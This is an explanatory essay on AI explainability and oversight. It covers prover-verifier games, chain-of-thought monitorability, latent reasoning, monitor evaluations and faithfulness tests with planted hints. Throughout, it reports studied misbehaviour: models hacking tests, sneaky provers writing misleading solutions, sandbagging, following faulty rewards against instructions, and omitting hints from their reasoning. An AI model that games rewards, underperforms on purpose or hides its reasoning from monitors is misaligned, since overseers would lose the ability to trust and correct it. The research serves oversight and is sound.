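share of cases it gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules,

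where *λ* is how much accuracy the user would give up to remove one rule. If *λ* is 0.01, a three-rule model with 32% errors scores 0.35 and beats a ten-rule model with 29% errors, which scores 0.39. Checking every possible set of rules would take far too long, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

### How often simple models do as well

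Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp looked for a trade-off between accuracy and explainability across many datasets, in areas such as medical diagnosis, pricing and bankruptcy. On almost 70% of the datasets, an organisation could use the more explainable model without losing accuracy, according to *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article about the study in the magazine INSEAD Knowledge.

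The detailed results are less favourable to simple models. On a standard measure of predictive performance, the best opaque model beat the best simple one on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The difference was small on most datasets, but the opaque model did far better on a few, and the simple model did much better on a few others. The 69% is compatible with the earlier figure if the article counts a small loss as no loss.

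Two features of the study may exaggerate the gap. For each dataset, the researchers compared the opaque model that scored highest on the test cases with the simple model that scored highest. They had more kinds of opaque model to choose from, so the opaque models had more chances of a lucky score. They also limited the simple models to seven rules, branches or weights, because people can keep only about that many things in mind. A bank's credit analyst could probably follow a longer model if she had an afternoon to study it.

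Opaque models had a larger advantage when no straight-line rule could separate the two outcomes, and a smaller one when much of the recorded information was irrelevant. This roughly fits Rudin's argument, since noisy data make it harder to tell good models apart.

The researchers also trained simple models on an opaque model's predictions instead of the real outcomes. On average, this made the simple models slightly more accurate, perhaps because the opaque model had already filtered out some of the noise. Developers build added explanations in the same way, but here the simple model could replace the opaque one. If the bank uses the simple model to decide who gets a loan, that model's rules are the real reasons for the decision, but they may be misleading if the opaque model still decides.

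An accuracy gap remains for images, sound, video and text, where an opaque model may sometimes be the only feasible option, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Babic and Cohen also expect interpretable models to be less accurate for some medical tasks, and would rather openly accept this tradeoff than rely on added explanations.

Rudin is more hopeful, even about images. She describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of earlier ones, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the opaque networks its designers started from. A viewer can see which parts the network matched, but may not be able to follow how it measured their similarity, because it learned that measure itself.

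Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate an interpretable one would be. Outsiders could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth having. The rule would work only if the organisations seriously tried to build the interpretable model, which they have little reason to do if they earn money from the opaque one.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

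Nobody can reduce a language model to seven rules, but it can write out its working for people to check. Training can make this working harder to follow. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a large model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, it became much more accurate but started solving each problem in several ways within one answer. Later in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, though its final answers were still correct.

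To keep the solutions readable, the researchers set up a game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be right. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and the developers had used about a thousand times more computation to train the prover initially. The game runs in rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions to each problem, and a program marks them right or wrong by comparing the final answer with the known one.
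2. The researchers train the verifier to give right solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
3. They train the prover in two roles. When its instructions tell it to be helpful, it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. When they tell it to be sneaky, it earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start the next round.

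Without the sneaky prover, the verifier might learn to reward something superficial, such as a tidy layout. The sneaky prover exploits such weaknesses, and the next verifier trains on the results. In an example from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly finds that Shawna is 9, then claims that 5 times 9 is 36. One from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to check the question to find the mistake.

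The game aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Neither is useful alone, because a verifier could be sound by rejecting everything, or accept every correct solution by accepting everything.

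Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the game has both properties exactly when it is in an equilibrium where the verifier commits to its scoring first and the provers then respond as well as possible. The proof assumes provers can write any solution, but real models are more limited, and training may never reach the equilibrium. In practice, the researchers could only check whether the verifier became harder to mislead. It did, in that sneaky provers needed more training in later rounds to find wrong solutions that scored highly.

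When the verifier was ten times smaller than usual, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to mislead, and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers had not tuned the training for every size, so better settings might have helped.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

The verifier was only a stand-in for human readers, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested people. They gave 75 contractors at most 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. Everyone saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and received no feedback. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

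The contractors could reliably judge solutions the model wrote before this training. After the model had trained only for correct answers, they took longer and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where a check is most useful. Over successive rounds of the game, by contrast, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end these were as easy to judge as the original model's.

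The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the original model, but its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of the model trained for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracy at 60% and 80%, respectively, so the legibility tax was about 20 percentage points.

These figures are from 2024 and cover only school mathematics, so they do not show how large the tax would be for newer models or other subjects. Even for this model, 20 points may be too high. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they made the prover work out and present its solution in the same text. They could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

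The researchers tested whether people can catch deliberately misleading solutions only in a pilot study of ten people, who had a minute for each solution. The participants were worse at judging misleading solutions from later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. If the decline is real, the game makes honest solutions easier to check but also produces a model that is better at misleading people. A developer would then have to be confident that the model in use behaves like the helpful prover.

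### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee train one model, the solver, only to get correct answers, in whatever style works, and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check.

The translator learns through a similar game. In its helpful role, it must keep the solver's final answer, and it generally gets a higher reward if the verifier gives the rewritten solution a high score. In its sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must write a convincing argument for a different one. Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

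| Model | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's solutions after translation | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

Translation lost one correct answer in 1,024. This is weak evidence that the method works, because the translator is rewarded for copying the solver's answer, and copying the whole solution word for word would have lost nothing. The method is useful only if the translations are easier to check, which Kim and Lee did not test with people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. A preliminary experiment with a smaller verifier showed limited improvement.

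The 22.3% may also make the joint method look worse than it is. That model had to write its checkable solution without a chain of thought first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have been another main cause of its low score. A fairer comparison would let it make rough notes before writing the version for the verifier. If it then scored close to 57%, most of the apparent loss of accuracy would come from making the model reason while writing its final answer. The solver and translator were also versions of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy stronger models would lose.

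Translation takes extra computation because another model has to write another solution. The monitorability tax is similar, in that developers use more computation instead of accepting lower accuracy. Like the original game, the training also needs problems with known answers. An overseer who wants help with questions that nobody can yet answer would have to hope that clear writing on questions with known answers carries over to them.

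### What a translated solution shows

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, and 99.8% of their translations did. This measure doesn't test whether the reasoning is the same. A translation can be a poor record of how the solver found the answer and still let a reader check the answer, like the mathematician's clean proof of a theorem she had guessed.

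A translation should also help the reader when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, because a wrong answer must rest on a faulty step. But the translator has to defend the solver's answer even when it is wrong. Kim and Lee note that in their mathematical model of the game, a helpful translator with a wrong answer has an incentive to mislead the verifier, just as a sneaky one does. The reward they used in the experiment only partly removes this incentive, so the reader still depends on her own and the verifier's ability to spot a bad argument.

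A borrower rejected by a bank's model can't check its prediction the way he could check a sum, because no series of steps can prove that he would have failed to repay. He needs to know which facts the model used, and a readable account produced by another model may get them wrong. Rudin's objection to added explanations therefore applies to his case, but it is much weaker in mathematics.

Even in mathematics, an overseer may want to know more than whether an answer is right. If she is deciding whether to trust the solver with harder problems, she would also want to know whether it works out its answers or merely recognises familiar questions. A neat translation could look the same in both cases. She would learn more from the solver's own working, provided it is readable and reflects how the solver reached the answer. Kirchner and colleagues see this as a reason to use a separate translator,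 since training the working itself to look good might lead a model to hide its intentions.

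## What is gained and lost when a language model thinks in readable text?

Overseers can often read a language model's working today. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, and the models mostly write it in ordinary prose. Developers did not have to design for this readability, and it may not last, because text carries information slowly from one step of a computation to the next and several research groups are trying to do without it.

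### Why people can read a chain of thought

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, neural networks that pass their input up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, and at the top the model picks the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a late layer's results can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token, which then becomes part of the next input.

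Suppose a model has 50 layers, each layer can do one step of reasoning, and a puzzle takes 500 steps that each depend on the one before. The model can do at most 50 steps before it has to write something, so it needs at least ten passes through its layers. The text it writes between passes is its working memory, like the numbers a person writes down during long division.

This shows that the model must write something, but not that people will be able to read it. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models don't, because they first learned to predict enormous amounts of human text and still use words roughly as people do.

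Even when a model writes readable reasoning on hard tasks, the overseer may not see everything that matters. The model might write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the rest inside its layers. On easy tasks it doesn't need to write anything, so the overseer depends on the model's habit of thinking out loud. Korbak and colleagues believe many of the most severe harms would require planning, and therefore writing, but they leave the question open. Some dangerous actions take very little thought, particularly if people have already trusted a system with important work.

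How candid a chain of thought is also depends on how developers train the model. People used to get a chain of thought by asking a chatbot to think step by step, and the chatbot's training pushed that text to look helpful and harmless, like any other reply. With reasoning models, developers usually reward the final answer and leave the chain of thought ungraded. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares it to private thought, which nobody punishes. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought before doing it. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee, by contrast, knew that readers of the transcripts could damage their reputations. A model's chain of thought can have a reader and still be candid, as long as developers don't use what the reader finds to train the model.

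### What readable text costs

The Chinese company DeepSeek had trouble with readability when it developed R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. A preliminary version, trained by reinforcement learning alone, mixed languages within a single chain of thought. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. If 100 of the 1,000 words in a chain of thought about an English question were Chinese, the model would get a reward of 0.9.

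When DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model, the language stayed consistent, while accuracy stayed about the same in mathematics and fell slightly in programming. The company accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read. The benefit is also small, because the reward only counts words in the intended language, so a muddled argument written entirely in English would still get the full reward.

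Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for its chain of thought, even just for style or length, may make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model decides. They don't rule the practice out, because it might also teach a model to reason more safely.

In 2025, Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found a more serious problem than mixed languages. Most of the models, though not Anthropic's Claude models, sometimes wrote chains of thought that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, and then gave clear answers. The chains of thought became less legible on harder questions, where overseers most need to read them.

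Jose also tested whether the illegible passages helped models answer. When he made models answer from the legible parts alone, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that they had been using the illegible parts. But when a model tried the same question many times, its illegible attempts were no more accurate than its legible ones. These results are hard to reconcile if illegible text is simply a more efficient code. Cutting passages out of a chain of thought may make a model less accurate even if it could have done just as well by writing clearly from the start. In that case, the strange text is a by-product of training, and developers could get rid of it without losing much accuracy.

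### Reasoning without text

Latent reasoning avoids text. When a model writes a token, it discards most of what it has computed. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, represents its state at each step with 768 numbers and then picks one of about 50,000 tokens, which can carry at most 16 bits of information. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 to skip the choice of token and feed the 768 numbers back in as the next input. They started with written solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with internal ones. The table compares this model with a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning, and counts each internal step as one token.

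| Task | Accuracy with written reasoning | Tokens | Accuracy with latent reasoning | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 42.9% | 25.0 | 34.1% | 8.2 |
| Simple logic problems | 98.8% | 92.5 | 99.8% | 9.0 |
| Logic problems that require search | 77.5% | 49.4 | 97.0% | 14.2 |

Latent reasoning took far fewer steps on all three tasks, but it was less accurate in mathematics. It did best on problems that required searching a network of relationships for the right path. Hao and colleagues suggest that an internal state can keep several possible next steps open at once, whereas a written sentence commits the model to one. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare in a large model.

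Jiaru Zou and colleagues applied a similar idea in 2025 to groups of agents, in which several copies of a model divide up a task. One might draft a plan, another criticise it and a third write the answer. The agents usually send each other text, but Zou and colleagues let them pass on their internal states directly, without additional training. On nine sets of test problems, accuracy was up to 14.6% higher than with the usual methods, and the agents wrote 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens and finished about four times as fast.

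At that rate, a discussion of 10,000 tokens would shrink to between 1,630 and 2,920. (The 14.6% is the best result, not the average.) An overseer of the ordinary group can read the plan and the criticism, but the same change that saves tokens leaves her able to read only what the last agent writes.

### How to measure what an overseer can detect

To decide whether such savings are worth it, a developer needs to know how useful the readable text is. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. The property may be misconduct, such as cheating on a test, or something harmless, such as relying on a hint.

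Monitorability is a less demanding standard than faithfulness. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that already knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the reasoning.

OpenAI's score multiplies two rates. The first is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the second is how often it leaves alone cases that don't. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 attempts at a task. A monitor flags 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right 80% of the time but score 0.

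The score is called g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. A monitor that flags cases at random can score up to 0.25, by flagging half of them, so a score of 0.3 is only slightly better than chance.

Some tests change the model's situation and check whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) sets out a correction that the score needs for these tests. Suppose a model answers B 20% of the time normally and 60% of the time when the question contains a hint that the answer is B. A third of its B answers to the hinted question would have happened anyway, so the monitor can get full marks on the first rate by attributing the other two-thirds to the hint. If it attributes only half of the B answers to the hint, its first rate is 0.5 divided by 0.667, or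 0.75.

### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. They are of three types:

- In intervention tests, the researchers change something, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor looks in the chain of thought for evidence that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that works only with certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
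- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that the researchers can verify independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answer. Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and more so when they thought for longer. However, monitorability was very low on a test called Scruples, which uses people's moral judgements about everyday stories to check whether a monitor can detect flattery of the user. This may be because agreeing with someone takes no working memory, so the model doesn't need to write anything about it.

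Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, and reasoning models monitored better when allowed to think for longer. When OpenAI tested this on its model o4-mini, extra thinking helped the monitor more if it could read the chain of thought than if it could see only actions and answers. Overseers who are weaker than the systems they check can therefore partly compensate by spending more time on the same text.

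The researchers also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint. This helped most when the model had thought only briefly the first time. The monitor got more information from the reply and the chain of thought behind it than from the reply alone. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming with the user, although they revealed more in their chain of thought. Transparency of reasons would have been less informative to the overseer than access to the chain of thought was.

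These tests may be easier for monitors than real oversight. The situations are artificial, and a model may detect that it is in a test. As models misbehave less often in tests, researchers also have fewer cases for estimating the share a monitor would catch.

Guan and colleagues found that this last problem had already misled them. During one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, the monitor's score for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, had seemed to fall. The test gave the model each problem 30 times with a reason to sandbag and 30 times without one, and counted only the problems it got wrong more often with the reason. But even if the reason has no effect, the model will get about half of all problems wrong more often with it by chance. The monitor then gets a low score for failing to detect sandbagging that never happened.

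The researchers now use 18 of every 30 attempts to select problems with a clear difference, one that chance alone would produce only about 2.5% of the time. They score the monitor on the other 12. If they used the same attempts for both, a problem selected for its unusually large difference would look more affected than it is. With the new method, fewer than 10% of problems qualified from about the 600th training step onwards, too few for a reliable score. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, and the old method had made this look like concealment.

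### Paying for monitorability with computation

Larger models do more computation for each token, so they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. To see how this affects monitoring, OpenAI trained models of different sizes, with about 100 times as much computation in initial training for the largest as for the smallest. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. Finally, it varied how long the models thought and compared the monitorability of equally capable models.

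"Monitoring Monitorability" found that a smaller model that thought for longer could match a larger one that thought briefly, and was easier to monitor. This requires extra computation, called the monitorability tax.

Suppose the cost of a token is proportional to the size of the model. A large model solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, while a model a tenth of its size needs 30,000, which cost as much as 3,000 of the large model's. With the smaller model, the developer pays 50% more and the monitor has 15 times as much text to examine. The user may also have to wait longer, which OpenAI did not take into account.

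The developer could instead use the additional computation to let the large model think for longer. The large model would then be slightly more capable than the small one, but much less monitorable. So the tax can also be slightly lower capability for the same amount of computation.

OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was a noticeable outlier in monitorability, so chance may have affected the comparison. The researchers also measured capability on mathematics, science and programming, the subjects in which they had trained the models. A small model that matches a large one in these subjects might do worse than it on unfamiliar work, which would make the tax higher.

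### Capability and monitorability can move separately

OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose at first, then stayed roughly level. This might suggest that training a model to reason better also makes it monitorable, without separate effort. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested that idea on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

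The researchers trained the models on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, or combinations of these. Instruction-following tasks reward a model for meeting explicit requirements in a request. None of the training rewarded monitorability. They then put hints into test questions and used another model to judge whether the chain of thought showed the hints' influence. The table gives the gains in monitorability on the same scale from 0 to 1, averaged over both models.

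| Training material | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the gain came early, as in OpenAI's runs, but its size depended heavily on the material. When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on science, it became slightly less monitorable even on science questions. (The early figures take the best result from the first 300 steps, so random variation alone would make them somewhat positive.)

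Better performance during training sometimes came with higher monitorability and sometimes with lower, depending on the model and the subject. Instruction-following tasks made the smaller model more monitorable but considerably worse at other work. It may be better to teach the other subjects first and instruction following afterwards. In that order, peak monitorability was 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 without instruction following. Some of this gain could come from the 400 additional training steps, although late training on other material had added little.

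Two other results concern how developers set up training. Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics with different limits on response length. Its average monitorability was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192, although the longer limit made it slightly more accurate. OpenAI's finding that longer thinking helps monitors is compatible with this, because OpenAI varied how long finished models thought, while Xiong and colleagues varied the limit during training. The difficulty of the training problems mattered more. Training on easy problems led to an average of 0.39 and training on hard ones to 0.21, a score that a monitor could beat by flagging half the cases at random. The model rarely solved the hard problems, so it had few rewards to learn from.

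The models were also less monitorable when the test questions were harder. This only seems to conflict with Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down. The argument does not apply to a model that copies the answer from a hint, because copying needs no working memory, however hard the question is.

Xiong and colleagues have some doubts about their own measure of monitorability. They looked at attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text as it writes. As monitorability rose, the models gave more weight to the question and, when writing the answer, less to their own reasoning. A model that gives a lot of weight to the question is likely to mention a hint in it, and will score well even if its reasoning has little influence on its answer.

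The researchers checked the monitorability scores by altering the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought to see whether the final answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, the results mostly agreed with the scores. For the smaller model, they agreed in mathematics but varied elsewhere, so that model's scores are less reliable.

### When the reward differs from the instructions

Hints are a convenient way to test monitors, but a model can also acquire a bad habit in training that nothing in the question reveals. Yan and Hewitt studied this with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to responses that exceeded it. In another, the model scored two responses that people had liked equally, and it earned more reward for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, it earned a reward for programs that passed some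 of their tests and failed others.

Three open models trained with faulty rewards followed the reward rather than their instructions in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for control versions whose rewards matched the instructions. A monitor that read the faulty-reward models' chains of thought flagged only 18% of these cases. In one task, a model might write about how to stay within a length limit and then produce a response three times too long.

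There is a simpler explanation for this than deception. The models had learned to write about whatever was in their instructions, and the training changed their answers without giving them any reason to write about the change. Going over a word limit also takes no planning, so the models could learn to do it without any written reasoning. The result shows that a monitor can't rely much on a model's habit of thinking out loud when the behaviour is easy.

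Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to tell the model during training what the reward favours. Developers may not know this yet, so Yan and Hewitt show a language model attempts from the training run that earned different rewards and ask it to guess. They then give each guess to an untrained copy of the model, keep the guess that most helps the copy earn rewards, and add it to the training questions. The model learns to discuss the reward in its chain of thought. For example, one model trained on the programming task wrote "We need to produce buggy solution".

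This method raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method leaves the faulty reward in place, so the model still misbehaves, but a developer who can see what the model has learned can correct the reward and retrain the model. It also avoids the risk of grading the chain of thought, because the reward still depends only on the answer.

### How newer models are changing

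Developers can fix a faulty reward, but some of the pressure on readable reasoning comes from improvements they want. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. It uses two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, since a model that can do more this way has less need to write. The second is controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should look like. A model that can't shape its reasoning when asked probably can't disguise it either. The 13 earlier reasoning models that OpenAI tested followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

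The study found that models reasoned better without a chain of thought if pretraining had made them better at predicting text. Some architectural changes also improved this reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-written training material could increase controllability. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

OpenAI's earlier finding that reinforcement learning left monitorability roughly unchanged can still be correct, because the earlier tests measured how well monitors performed, while these measures concern what a model might be able to do. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect. According to the news site Inc. Russia, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading a monitor in some tests.

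One change in architecture has attracted particular concern. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looped Transformers, in part of its model Astra. In a looped Transformer, information goes through some of the layers several times before the model writes the next token. If the 50-layer model from the earlier example went through 20 of its layers four times, it could do 110 steps for each token instead of 50. It could then solve the 500-step puzzle in five passes instead of ten, writing only about half as much. According to Fortune, the method saves computing power, which matters to businesses that find the best models expensive. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a trade-off in which models seem to become more capable while their reasoning may become less transparent.

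Gizmodo reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's previous models. We can't tell from these reports how much of the change is due to the architecture, because Astra was also more capable than its predecessors, and OpenAI's research suggests that better pretraining reduces the need to write out reasoning whatever the architecture.

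Korbak and colleagues think developers can sometimes justify making a model's reasoning less readable. If grading the reasoning made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor, for example, they think a developer could reasonably accept the loss. They suggest that a developer whose model becomes less monitorable during training might go back to an earlier version, and that one who adopts a less readable architecture should explain the decision when releasing the model.

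They make no recommendation about whether to show chains of thought to the public. Users who could read them might report problems that the developer missed. But a company that worried about embarrassing screenshots might start training its models to write reasoning that looks respectable, and its own monitors would then find fewer problems in it.

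## Do explanations help people judge an AI system's work?

Developers use monitors to check a chain of thought for misbehaviour, but most people who read an AI system's explanation want to know whether to accept its answer. The explanation helps them only if they can tell explanations of right answers from explanations of wrong ones. To predict the system's next answer, they also need the explanation to be faithful.

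### Planted hints

Researchers also use planted hints to test whether a chain of thought is faithful. Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the answer that a hint suggested, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so readers can't take length as a sign of faithfulness.

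In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning in those cases showed that the answer depended on the hint. It judged that the reasoning did so in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did not predict its score well.

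Young also scored the cases by searching for telltale words, such as "professor", and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table shows how often each method found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
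| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The table omits a hint that always put the wrong answer first in the list. It changed few answers, and a search for words cannot detect it.)

The methods' results differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. A model might write that a professor favours B and then argue for B as though the professor's view had made no difference. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint may not. The method also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first by the word search, with 98.9%, but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%.

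DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. This doesn't show that models have become more candid since 2025, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. Young's study also leaves out the leading closed models, which people cannot download.

Someone who sees only the final reply learns much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its replies. Young interprets this as suppression, but the model was told to select exactly one answer, so a short reply may leave out the hint along with the rest of the reasoning.

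These tests may also count some faithful reasoning as unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider option B and find a good argument for it. The chain of thought would then give the argument that settled the answer and omit only the hint that prompted the model to reconsider. This is less likely when every hint is wrong, although the model could still rely on a mistaken argument that it writes out in full.

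### Right answers with the wrong reasons

Cornish and Rogers, whose work Young describes, tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, using both helpful and harmful hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. An explanation can therefore leave out where a correct answer came from.

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24, and the answer, 408, appears elsewhere in its input. The model can copy 408 and then write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408. The steps are correct and lead to the answer, but the model would have answered 408 without them. A reader can't distinguish this from a real calculation. If training rewards only the final answer, the model gets the same reward for copying 408 as for calculating it.

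The same thing can happen without a hint, on questions so easy that the model doesn't need its written reasoning. Researchers can test whether the model is using a line by changing 68 to 78 in it and checking whether the answer changes from 408 to 418. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them, and found that Claude models depended on their written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also injects errors, and links the difference to task difficulty.

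Working like this, which the model didn't use to reach its answer, can mislead someone testing the model. A model that copies answers when they are available could get every question right in the test and many wrong in ordinary use.

### People who take advice from an AI

Most users read a model's explanation and decide whether to follow its advice, since they can't alter its reasoning to see what happens. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied people making such decisions on three sets of tasks, with an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's help did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations did not increase this advantage, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

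This can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose an AI gives a doctor yes-or-no advice that is right 70% of the time. She accepts 90% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, so her decisions are right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%, of the time. Then the AI starts to explain its advice, and she accepts 96% of the right advice and 64% of the wrong advice. The second figure rises more because she was already accepting nearly all the right advice. She is still right 78% of the time, because the explanations prevent some of her mistakes but cause just as many new ones.

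If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same changes would raise her accuracy from 86% to 90%. She would also reach 90% by copying the AI without reading anything, so the gain wouldn't show that the explanations had helped her judge the advice. This may be why earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone did better than both the person and the best team, a pattern that Bansal and colleagues point out.

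The problem of combining people with AI goes beyond explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who are worse than the AI at a task probably also find it hard to tell which of its advice to reject.

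Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or programs. People with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with help would do better than about 70% of people without it. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

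Vaccaro and colleagues report that AI help produced a larger gain over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. This is also the comparison in which simply accepting more advice from a strong AI would raise the score. They warn that the analysis is exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in several ways. Having the person and the AI handle different parts of a task was associated with better results in both comparisons.

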